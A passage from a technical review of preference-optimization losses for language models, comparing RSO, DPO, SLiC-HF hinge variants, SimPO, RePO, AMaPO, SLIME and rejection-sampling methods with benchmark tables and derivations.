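The percentages are the share of prompts on which raters chose that response, and the numbers in brackets are average quality scores from 1 to 5. When RSO used the logistic loss, raters chose its response more than twice as often as the DPO response on both tasks, 48% to 21% on TL;DR and 31% to 15% on dialogue. They had no preference on the remaining prompts.

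The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but it reports 47 raters with a median of 16 tasks each. If the mean were close to the median, that would be about 750 ratings, or roughly 60 prompts for each row of the table, though a few very active raters could make the number higher. With 60 prompts, chance would produce a split as uneven as 48% to 21% about 2% of the time, and one as uneven as 31% to 15% about 9% of the time. The normalized hinge gave nearly the same results on both tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

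On TL;DR, raters preferred summaries from the models trained on direct pairs to those from the models trained on SFT-sampled pairs, the reverse of PaLM 2-L's ordering. The three-way format could explain part of this. The SFT-sampled and target-sampled models learned from the same SFT model's text and the same ranking model's labels, so their summaries may be similar, and the better one would then take votes from the other. But the quality scores don't have this problem, and they also favor direct pairs, by 0.10 with the logistic loss and 0.12 with the normalized hinge.

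This matters for SLiC-HF because Zhao and colleagues relied on the ranking model to conclude that sampled pairs were better than direct ones, and never showed raters the direct variant. The only human evidence for summarization favors direct pairs. On dialogue, sampled pairs are better according to both people and PaLM 2-L.

The study provides less evidence about the losses. Raters never compared logistic and normalized hinge responses side by side, so the lack of a clear winner is inferred from separate comparisons. On dialogue, the normalized hinge models got higher quality scores than the logistic ones for all three sources of preference pairs, but such scores can shift between rating sessions that show raters different sets of responses.

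### Tuning β, γ and the regularization weight

Liu and colleagues varied the slope $\gamma$ over 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 (margins of 200, 20 and 2) and the KL strength $\beta$ used in sampling over 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5. The best values were $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$. SLiC-HF's margin of 1 was outside the range they tried.

Both sweeps used TL;DR, with the ranking model's win rate as the metric. That is an odd way to choose $\beta$, which is meant to limit the damage from errors in the ranking model, because the model's own scores can't reveal those errors. Statistical rejection sampling with a $\beta$ of 0.5 beat a $\beta$ of zero, which keeps the 8 highest-scoring samples of the 64, although one would expect this metric to favor zero. A possible reason is that the 8 best samples are too alike to make informative pairs. The grid was coarse, however, and the paper doesn't report a similar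 sweep on dialogue.

For the cross-entropy term from SLiC-HF, they tried weights from 0 to 500 with the raw hinge and SFT-sampled pairs.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 | λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L win rate | 67.34 | 67.64 | 67.79 | 67.84 | 67.44 |
| Ranking-model win rate | 90.15 | 90.45 | 90.25 | 90.83 | 90.06 |

The PaLM 2-L scores span half a point, and Liu and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy term. Such a small spread is a little suspicious. If the loss is the hinge plus 500 times the cross-entropy, as in the formula, the cross-entropy should far outweigh the hinge and pull the model back toward ordinary fine-tuning, where the win rate would be far below 90%. The weights in the table are probably on some other scale. The sweep also doesn't cover direct pairs, where SLiC-HF's summaries kept growing longer and a restraining term would be most useful.

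### A larger policy and a new task

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using an 11-billion-parameter policy with the logistic loss. They also tested transfer to CNN/DailyMail news summaries using the 770-million-parameter policy with all three losses. In this test, the SFT and ranking models had been trained only on Reddit data. The direct runs used Reddit preferences, while the sampled runs used newly sampled summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The scores are PaLM 2-L win rates.

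| Setting | Direct | SFT-sampled | Target-sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 11 billion, logistic | 85.03 | 85.66 | 86.01 |
| Dialogue, 11 billion, logistic | 52.80 | 66.79 | 70.26 |
| CNN/DailyMail, logistic | 37.36 | 38.63 | 39.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail, normalized hinge | 33.91 | 40.63 | 42.18 |
| CNN/DailyMail, raw hinge | 33.63 | 33.21 | 35.46 |

The paper reports relative gains over DPO at 11 billion parameters of 1.1% on TL;DR and 33.1% on dialogue, or about 1.0 and 17.5 percentage points. Rejection sampling accounts for 0.35 points of the gain on TL;DR, which is within the judge's noise, and 3.5 points on dialogue. Using a larger policy also improved results much more than any change of method. On dialogue, DPO with 11 billion parameters scored 52.80%, and RSO with 770 million scored 40.98%.

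On CNN/DailyMail, target-sampled pairs gave the best results with every loss, beating SFT-sampled pairs by 1.1 to 2.3 points. With target-sampled pairs, the normalized hinge loss beat the logistic loss by 2.5 points, whereas the logistic loss did better on the other two tasks. This reversal is another reason not to put much weight on small differences between the two losses. On average, PaLM 2-L still judged the reference summaries better than each model's outputs.

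### Missing comparisons

The study has no PPO baseline. Liu and colleagues explain that they lacked expertise in RLHF and that DPO had already proved competitive with it. *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticized this omission and the lack of results on standard alignment benchmarks. The omission matters more for RSO than it did for DPO, because DPO's main convenience is that it needs neither a ranking model nor a large sampling run, and RSO needs both. Anyone equipped to run RSO therefore already has much of what PPO requires, though PPO also needs memory for four models and laborious tuning.

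Liu and colleagues also left out RRHF because they had no access to other language models to supply the responses it ranks. RRHF, a 2023 method, ranks responses from several models and trains with a hinge-like loss with zero margin, plus a fine-tuning term. They expected their sampling method to improve RRHF as well, since RRHF's loss is so close to SLiC's, but they did not test this.

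## Hinge losses tested and revised, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, other research groups used hinge losses as baselines for newer methods, mostly on chat data. SLiC trailed DPO badly in one set of tests and matched it in another. The groups tested different losses under the same name, which probably explains most of the difference.

### The raw hinge on chat data

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared a new loss with eight existing ones on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two setups for each model. Their SLiC-HF baseline is the raw hinge plus a cross-entropy term whose target is the preferred response. In the base setup, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences. In the instruct setup, they started from the developer's released chat model, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate scoring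 model to pick the best and worst. The instruct setup is therefore close to SLiC-HF with sampled pairs.

Their main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. The table shows win rates in percent, corrected for length.

| | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
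| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SLiC-HF improved on the starting model every time but trailed DPO by 2.7 to 13.4 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder prompts, it beat DPO in one setup (18.9% versus 16.3% on Mistral instruct) and trailed it in the other three.

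The cause seems to be the raw log likelihood, summed over all the tokens of a response, rather than the shape of the loss. SLiC-HF and CPO (contrastive preference optimization) both use this sum, and the two were never more than 2 points apart, even though CPO replaces the hinge with a logistic loss. Meng and colleagues' ablation also supports this explanation. SimPO divides each log likelihood by the length of the response, and when they removed this step, its win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral instruct. The model also began to write long, repetitive answers.

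The SLiC-HF baseline was also tested with unfavorable margins. Meng and colleagues searched four values between 0.1 and 2, whereas the RSO paper had found a margin of 20 best even for short summaries. For answers of a few hundred tokens, a lead of 2 in total log-probability is very small, so many pairs would have stopped contributing to the hinge loss almost immediately. But a wider margin might not have helped the raw hinge, because it showed signs of over-optimization at 20 in the RSO paper.

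### The normalized hinge and over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested the normalized hinge, without a cross-entropy term, against DPO and IPO. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 of OpenAI's TL;DR preference pairs, using seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of loss and model size. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

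DPO and SLiC performed about equally well. With all three losses (DPO, SLiC and IPO), the win rate rose as the model moved away from the SFT model and then fell. Runs with weak regularization often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO over-optimized less and kept the KL divergence lower at the same $\beta$. The 1-billion-parameter models did worst with every loss. The same rise and fall appeared when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogues.

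Gao and colleagues had fitted a curve for over-optimization against a reward model, and it also fits these offline runs:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The exact formula therefore matters less than the win rate's rise and fall.

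Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether they could use training statistics to decide when to stop training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate. A hinge loss near zero is therefore weak evidence that the model is good. Adding a length penalty to DPO didn't prevent over-optimization, so length bias can't be its only cause.

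### Why the preferred response can become less probable

Because pairwise losses control only the gap, both responses can lose probability during training. To see how this happens, let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the gradients of the two log likelihoods with respect to the model's weights. While a pair is below the margin, the hinge moves the weights along $u_+ - u_-$. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the preferred response's log likelihood by about

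$$\eta\left(\|u_+\|^2 - u_+ \cdot u_-\right)$$

This is negative when $u_+ \cdot u_-$ exceeds $\|u_+\|^2$. That happens when the two responses are similar, so a change in the weights affects both, and it affects the rejected one more. The logistic loss multiplies the expression by a positive weight, so the sign is the same.

*3D-Properties* emphasizes a different imbalance. When the loss is differentiated with respect to the probabilities, the gradient for the rejected response is $P(y^+)/P(y^-)$ times as large as the gradient for the preferred one. As the rejected response becomes less probable, training increasingly consists of suppressing it. A raw hinge with a margin of 1 limits this ratio to about 2.7, because updates stop once the ratio reaches that value, while DPO sets no limit. However, the gradients with respect to the log likelihoods are equal in size, so this imbalance doesn't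 by itself prove that the preferred response's probability will fall.

SLiC's cross-entropy term works directly on the problem. If its target is the preferred response, the change becomes

$$\eta\left((1+\lambda)\|u_+\|^2 - u_+ \cdot u_-\right)$$

Suppose $\|u_+\|^2$ is 1 and $u_+ \cdot u_-$ is 1.3. Without the cross-entropy term, the preferred response's log-likelihood falls by 0.3 per unit of step size. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it rises by 0.2, and any $\lambda$ above 0.3 is enough to make it rise. Once the pair clears the margin, only the cross-entropy term is left, and the likelihood rises. If the target is a separate reference, as in Google's version, the protection depends on how similar the reference and the preferred response are.

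#### Where the lost probability goes

The loss doesn't determine where probability goes when it leaves both responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, in which one label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and $y_3$ never appears. DPO's loss is lowest whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally probable. A policy that almost always writes $y_3$ can therefore have the same loss as one that splits its probability evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The hinge loss allows even more policies, because it is flat for any gap between minus and plus the margin.

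They also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a branching tree, first on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, a lot of probability moved to paths that were not in the preference data, and the probability of the preferred path often fell. Three more runs of DPO gave noticeably different outcomes, as expected if the loss has many solutions.

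In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao and colleagues add a calibration term that ties each response's normalized log likelihood to a target, so the loss depends on the absolute values as well as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The term can be added to the hinge loss as easily as to the logistic loss. Unlike SLiC's cross-entropy term, it also gives the rejected response a target, which limits how far training can push down that response's likelihood.

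#### Some of the fall is normal

The likelihood of preferred responses can fall during preference training without any damage to the model. Practitioners usually fine-tune the SFT model on these responses, so the responses are roughly typical of its output. Their average change in log likelihood is then approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is negative for any policy that differs from the SFT model. In the three-response toy case, moving from the SFT model to the ideal target policy at $\beta = 0.5$ lowers the average log likelihood of the SFT model's samples by 0.27, even though the best response becomes more than three times as probable.

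Rafailov and colleagues again found that win rates rose at first and then dropped as the preferred responses became less probable. Meng and colleagues saw something similar in SimPO, where a larger margin steadily lowered the likelihood of preferred responses while the win rate rose and then dropped. A good cross-entropy weight would therefore limit the fall in likelihood without eliminating it.

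### RePO: a hinge on average log likelihoods

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, put a hinge on SimPO's length-averaged likelihoods. The lead in average log likelihood per token is

$$M = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. With slope $\gamma$ and margin $\delta$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\gamma(M - \delta)}\right), \qquad L_{\text{RePO}} = \max(0,\; \delta - M)$$

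RePO needs no SFT model during training and has no cross-entropy term or weight $\lambda$, so the margin is its only new setting. Its loss is SLiC-HF's hinge with averaged likelihoods. For a single pair, this is close to the contrastive part of BRIO's loss, which left the model unable to generate text when used alone. RePO avoids this problem, possibly because it trains for only one pass at a very low learning rate.

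Leaving out the SFT model reduces memory use and running time, though estimates vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, but cautions that a model can drift more easily without a reference. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less peak memory per GPU for SimPO than for an ordinary DPO implementation. Computing DPO's reference likelihoods in advance removes the memory advantage.

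#### RePO as the limit of SimPO

Wu and colleagues prove that SimPO becomes RePO as its slope $\gamma$ goes to infinity. SimPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to $\gamma s$, where $s = \sigma(\gamma(\delta - M))$. As $\gamma$ grows, $s$ approaches 1 for every pair below the margin $\delta$ and 0 for every pair above it, which are the hinge's weights. The table shows $s$ for a margin of 0.4.

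| Lead $M$ | SimPO, γ = 2.5 | SimPO, γ = 10 | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 0 |

The proof has a gap because the factor $\gamma$ in front of $s$ also goes to infinity, so the gradient for a pair below the margin diverges instead of converging to RePO's. Wu and colleagues respond that the Adam optimizer rescales gradients by their recent size, which cancels a constant factor. This is reasonable in practice but depends on the optimizer. Dividing SimPO's loss by $\gamma$ is simpler. The divided loss converges to RePO's and never differs from it by more than $\log 2/\gamma$, which is 0.07 at $\gamma = 10$.

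Raising SimPO's slope from 1 to 10 improved its AlpacaEval 2 results on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the gains leveled off near RePO's score. This is consistent with RePO being the limit of SimPO as the slope increases.

A second, less useful theorem shows that a hinge with a margin of zero is the closest convex approximation from below to the 0-1 loss, which counts wrongly ranked pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that the hinge shares the 0-1 loss's best solutions. This holds for one pair, but not for a model that has to trade pairs off against each other. If a model can either rank two pairs wrongly by 0.1 each, for a total hinge loss of 0.2, or rank one correctly by 1 and the other wrongly by 1, for a total of 1.0, minimizing the hinge loss selects the option with more mistakes. The best margins in practice were also well above zero.

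#### Filtering pairs

Pairs above the margin have no effect on the weights, so RePO filters its data as it trains. In a run of 467 steps with a margin of 0.4, 48% of pairs were above the margin at step 200 and 58% at step 400. Wu and colleagues describe this as "less data, better alignment". The filter saves little compute because the model still has to process every pair to check it against the margin. A filtered pair can affect the weights again if its lead falls below the margin.

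#### Results on Llama 3 and Gemma 2

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, both starting from the released chat models. A strong reward model ranked the models' own answers to form the preference pairs. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected, and all figures are win rates in percent.

| | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2, Arena-Hard |
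|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.0 | 22.4 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.9 | 29.3 | 65.1 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 58.8 |
| DPO with a hinge | 50.3 | 38.2 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| SimPO | 55.6 | 33.6 | 72.4 | 57.8 |
| RePO | 57.7 | 35.2 | 73.6 | 59.1 |

RePO beat SimPO in every column, but only by 1.2 to 2.1 points. A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the two are roughly equal in quality. They are also roughly equal on Mistral 7B, where RePO led by 0.2 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Llama 3 with weaker labels, RePO led by 2.9 points. Its main advantage is that it has one fewer setting to tune.

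The row for DPO with a hinge is more informative about the SLiC family. Wu and colleagues replaced DPO's logistic loss with a hinge and kept the normalized, summed likelihoods, which gives the RSO paper's normalized hinge loss. It beat DPO by 2.1 to 5.4 points in all four columns and also beat RePO on Arena-Hard. Earlier tests on summarization had found the hinge and logistic losses about equal.

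The hybrid RePO++ keeps the logistic weights below the margin and sets them to zero above it. Applied to DPO, it did slightly better than the plain hinge on Llama 3's AlpacaEval 2 score (50.8%) and Gemma 2's Arena-Hard score (65.7%), and worse on the other two scores. The cutoff, which both versions have, is probably what helps.

SLiC-HF did poorly again, but its scores for Mistral and for Llama 3 with weaker labels are identical to Meng and colleagues' figures, so those two rows are not a second test. SLiC-HF's results in the table above are new.

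#### Sensitivity to the margin

The margin is the only setting, so results depend heavily on choosing it well. Both models had their best length-corrected win rates at margins between 0.4 and 0.6. The rate was low at zero and declined above 0.6, and Gemma 2's raw win rate fell sharply at 0.8. Wu and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default, but they found that decreasing the margin from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than a fixed value.

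These margins are per token, so for two 200-token answers a margin of 0.4 means a total lead of 80. That is 40 times the largest margin in Meng and colleagues' SLiC-HF search, which is further reason to think their margins were too small for the baseline to learn enough.

#### Does the cross-entropy term protect other skills?

Preference training can damage skills that the preference data don't cover, and a likelihood term might prevent this. Wu and colleagues' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, are a partial test. Llama 3 8B scored 68.7% before preference training.

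| | Cross-entropy term | Weaker labels | Stronger labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | yes | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| CPO | yes | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| RRHF | yes | 66.1 | 58.7 |
| DPO | no | 49.8 | 73.0 |
| SimPO | no | 50.7 | 71.3 |
| RePO | no | 66.5 | 69.4 |

With the weaker labels, the three methods that have the term kept nearly all of the model's math ability, while DPO and SimPO lost about 18 points. RePO did equally well without the term. With the stronger labels, the pattern disappeared, and RRHF, which has the term, had the largest drop. The evidence suggests that the term can help when the preference data are poor, but other aspects of the loss function can have the same effect.

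### AMaPO: a different margin for each pair

SimPO and RePO use the same margin for every pair. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that this gives too much weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly and, in DPO's case, too little to those it gets wrong. Their method sets the margin separately for each pair. It keeps SimPO's logistic loss, so it is not a hinge loss.

Let $r$ be a pair's length-averaged lead times the slope, and let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of $r$ in the current batch. The method first computes a difficulty score, and then the margin $h$:

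$$m = \max\left(\frac{\mu - r}{s}\,\mu,\; 0\right), \qquad h = \begin{cases} k\,e^{m} & \text{if } m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \end{cases}$$

The method adds one setting, the constant $k$, and its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(r - h)})$, where $h$ is the margin. If the batch mean is 1, the standard deviation is 2 and $k$ is 3, a pair with $r = -1$ has a margin of 8.2 and gets nearly full weight in the update. At $r = 0.9$, just below the mean, the margin is 3.2 and the weight is 0.90. At $r = 1.1$, the margin is zero and the weight drops to 0.25. The loss is close to a hinge whose cutoff is the batch mean, except that pairs above the cutoff still have some influence.

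When the batch mean is negative, as it may be early in training, the formula's difficulty score has the wrong sign. The pairs that the model ranks best then get large margins, and those it ranks worst get none.

On AlpacaEval 2, AMaPO beat SimPO by 4.4 points on Llama 3 base (26.4% to 22.0%) and by 1.4 to 2.8 points in the other three setups. In ablations on Llama 3 base, every part of the margin formula helped. On Llama 3 instruct, however, the full method scored 46.1%, lower than a version that didn't set the margin to zero for correctly ranked pairs (48.6%) and a version without the adaptive scaling (47.2%). The case for per-pair margins is thus weaker on models that already have good instruction training.

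AMaPO's results are weak evidence about SLiC. Its SLiC scores again come from Meng and colleagues, who used the raw hinge, while its analysis of SLiC uses the normalized hinge. Deng and colleagues also describe the hinge's gradient as growing with the lead, but it is constant until the lead reaches the margin, so their conclusion that SLiC neglects difficult pairs is not well supported.

### SLIME: the likelihood term returns

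Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a length-averaged hinge with a term that raises the likelihood of the preferred response, which makes it the closest of these methods to SLiC-HF's original design. The loss has three parts:

$$-0.1\,\ell_+ \;+\; 0.1\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\log p_t - 1.25)^{2.5}\big] \;+\; \max(0,\, 1.5 - M)\;\sigma\big(-2.5(M - 1)\big)$$

Here $\ell_+$ is the preferred response's average log likelihood, $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ in the rejected response, and $\mathrm{softplus}(z)$ is $\log(1+e^z)$.

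The middle part keeps the model from suppressing the rejected response too much, since rejected answers usually still contain good grammar and partly correct reasoning. Before it is multiplied by 0.1, this part is about 0.04 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 21 for one with probability 0.01. The last part is a hinge with a margin of 1.5, multiplied by a sigmoid that lowers the pair's weight as the lead passes 1. The weight is 0.22 when the lead reaches the margin.

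Afanasyev and Iov trained three small models on UltraFeedback, using one third of the data for supervised fine-tuning and the rest for preference training. Each cell shows the MT-Bench score (out of 10) followed by the Arena-Hard win rate against a released Gemma 3 4B chat model.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 4.56, 7.5% | 5.40, 32.1% | 4.71, 7.6% |
| DPO | 4.92, 11.1% | 5.30, 39.0% | 5.15, 11.8% |
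| SimPO | 4.22, 7.6% | 5.72, 25.8% | 5.03, 0.7% |
| SLIME | 5.49, 9.7% | 5.93, 39.8% | 6.15, 13.1% |

SLIME had the best MT-Bench score on all three models. On Arena-Hard it was about level with DPO: their scores differed by 0.8 to 1.4 points, and each score had an uncertainty of roughly 1 to 2 points. The Arena-Hard scores probably deserve more weight, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and Meng and colleagues had found that it separates methods poorly.

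In the table, SimPO collapses to 0.7% on Gemma 3. Afanasyev and Iov attribute this to the model unlearning its preferred responses, but they measured only benchmark scores, not likelihoods. They also used the same SimPO settings for all three models, although Meng and colleagues had found that tuning matters a great deal.

The ablation on Gemma 3 is the most direct evidence for the likelihood term. Removing the term lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, a larger drop than from removing any other part, and the Arena-Hard win rate from 13.1% to 11.1%. This evidence is thin because it comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and a single random seed. Afanasyev and Iov also did not compare SLIME with SLiC-HF or RePO, so it isn't clear that the middle term and the sigmoid improve on a plain hinge with cross-entropy. SLIME has seven settings to tune, compared with one for RePO.

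### What training software offers

The hinge losses in Hugging Face's and PyTorch's libraries are normalized and have no cross-entropy term. Rafailov and colleagues' tests and Wu and colleagues' results for DPO with a hinge are therefore a better guide to these losses than SLiC-HF's low scores on AlpacaEval 2.

Wu and colleagues released research code for RePO, and adding one line of code to SimPO turns it into RePO++. Afanasyev and Iov released research code for SLIME, which they built on TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the DPO Trainer. Margins do not carry over between Hugging Face's hinge loss and RePO's, because Hugging Face's uses the preferred response's lead totaled over the whole response, while RePO's uses the lead per token.

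## Sampling closer to the trained model after RSO, 2024 to 2026

In the RSO experiments, the source of the preference pairs mattered more than the loss. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe two mismatches between the training responses and the model being trained that could explain this. The first exists before training starts, if other models wrote the responses. The second grows during training, as the model moves away from the SFT model. Sampling from the SFT model removes the first mismatch, and RSO also tries to anticipate the second by selecting samples that resemble the intended final model's output. Later work tested that selection step, simplified it, or replaced it with new samples from the model during training.

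### How many samples a distant target needs

RSO accepts a response less often the further its reward falls below the best one, measured in units of the KL strength $\beta$. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, pointed out that the acceptance rate therefore shrinks exponentially as this gap grows relative to $\beta$. For a typical gap of 1, the rate is $\exp(-1/\beta)$:

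| β | Acceptance rate | Candidates needed to accept 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 59 |
| 0.3 | 0.036 | 224 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | about 176,000 |

RSO's 64 candidates would be just about enough at its default $\beta$ of 0.5. At 0.1, the code would keep roughly the 8 best of the 64.

The formula gives a worst-case acceptance rate, because a few very good samples can raise the average a lot. In the three-response toy case, the SFT model's average reward is 0.75 below the best, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the formula gives a rate of about 0.0006. The true rate is about 10%, because the SFT model writes the best response one time in ten. The formula is more accurate when the best responses are rare, as they probably are in long text.

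### Reaching the target in smaller steps

Xiong and colleagues approach the target in stages. The first stage uses a large $\beta$, so that the SFT model's samples can approximate the target policy. The newly trained model then supplies the candidates for a stage with a smaller $\beta$, and the process repeats.

Suppose the gap is 1 and the final $\beta$ is 0.1. In a single step, about 1 candidate in 22,000 passes. With 11 equal stages, each stage multiplies the distribution by $\exp(r/1.1)$ and accepts $\exp(-1/1.1)$, or about 40%, of its candidates. One accepted response then takes about 2.5 candidates per stage, or 27 in total.

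This saving depends entirely on training the model between stages. Filtering the same SFT samples 11 times would gain nothing, because 0.40 multiplied by itself 11 times is again 0.000045. The model has to learn each intermediate target well enough to generate plenty of samples from it, and any errors carry over into the next stage.

Xiong and colleagues ran their experiments in three stages, with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the DPO loss. Their rejection sampling was much less strict than in the theory. They drew 8 candidates per prompt and kept 2, with a separate sampling coefficient of 3, at which a response scoring 1 point below the best passes 72% of the time. The experiments therefore mainly test repeated DPO on new samples, and only weakly test staged rejection sampling.

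The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth for both labeling pairs and judging results. The "other prompts" in the table come from UltraFeedback, which the models had not trained on. GPT-4 compared each method with DPO on 100 prompts, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward, other prompts | GPT-4 score against DPO |
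|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 2.15 | 1.71 | 50% |
| RSO, one round | 2.25 | 1.89 | 53% |
| Multi-step RSO, three rounds | 2.59 | 2.41 | 57% |
| DPO with new gold labels, three rounds | 2.67 | 2.46 | 65% |

Three rounds of RSO scored 0.34 higher on the gold reward than one round, which scored only 0.10 higher than DPO. Length doesn't explain the gain, since the three-round answers were about as long as DPO's (240 tokens against 241) and shorter than one-round RSO's (275). The one-round baseline may be a little weak, though, because it used at most 24 candidates per prompt instead of 64.

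The last row is the only one in which the gold model labeled new responses during training. It used about 77,000 gold labels in total, the same as DPO, but 52,000 of them were for responses from later rounds. Multi-step RSO used no new gold labels and relied on a smaller reward model fitted to the original ones. It still came within 0.08 of the last row on gold reward, so most of the benefit seems to come from new samples rather than new labels. The gap was wider in GPT-4's judgments, but 100 prompts are too few to measure it precisely.

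#### What repeated rounds do to the KL penalty

With several rounds, one has to decide which model the loss should use as the reference. Xiong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference in every round. *BPO* (2024) instead recommends staying close to the model that generated the samples. If each round takes the previous round's model as its reference, and each round reaches its target exactly, the policy after $k$ rounds is

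$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the target policy for a KL strength of $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ aim at the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.1$, and a sixth round moves further from the initial reference. Updating the reference every round keeps the steps small but doesn't limit the total distance, so the number of rounds also affects the regularization strength, and over-optimization remains a risk.

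### RS-DPO: keeping pairs with a large reward gap

In RS-DPO, Khaki and colleagues use "rejection sampling" to mean discarding response pairs with similar rewards, rather than sampling from a target policy as RSO does. They sample 16 responses per prompt from the SFT model and score each with a reward model. Of the 120 possible pairs, they keep those for which $\sigma\big((r_i - r_j)/\tau\big)$ exceeds a threshold, where $\tau$ is a temperature, and run DPO on them. With $\tau = 1$ and a threshold of 0.85, the two rewards have to differ by at least 1.7. RS-DPO therefore selects pairs that are easy to tell apart, while RSO compares good responses with slightly better ones.

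The tests used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with prompts from Anthropic's dialogues and from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. Each cell gives the MT-Bench score, then the win rate on an early version of AlpacaEval. The win rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

| Training | Anthropic dialogues | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 5.12, 60.2% | 5.12, 60.2% |
| DPO, original pairs | 5.26, 65.3% | 5.14, 65.6% |
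| DPO, best and worst of 16 samples | 5.34, 72.5% | 5.24, 69.2% |
| RS-DPO, threshold 0.85 | 5.49, 74.2% | 5.24, 72.3% |
| PPO | 5.22, 69.2% | 4.95, 65.2% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most useful because both runs had the same number of pairs. In the WebGPT column, the reward model was trained only on the original WebGPT pairs, so the sampled pairs added no human judgment. The sampled pairs still did better on both benchmarks, by 0.1 on MT-Bench and 3.6 points on AlpacaEval. This is modest evidence for sampling from the model itself, and it agrees with the dialogue results in the RSO paper.

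The threshold adds less, between 1.7 and 3.1 points on AlpacaEval, which is within the noise. Results are also sensitive to its value. Lowering it to 0.80 raised the AlpacaEval score on the dialogues to 79.7%, but with a better reward model on WebGPT, the same change lowered the score from 74.9% to 67.6%. The PPO runs are weak evidence of how well PPO can perform, because limited memory forced Khaki and colleagues to compress both the policy and the reward model to 8 bits.

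### RainbowPO: rejection sampling as one component among seven

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sorted the changes other groups had made to DPO into seven components and tested them on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their baseline already used pairs sampled from the model, which wrote five answers to each prompt. A reward model then picked the best and the worst. Any gain from rejection sampling could therefore only come from the selection step.

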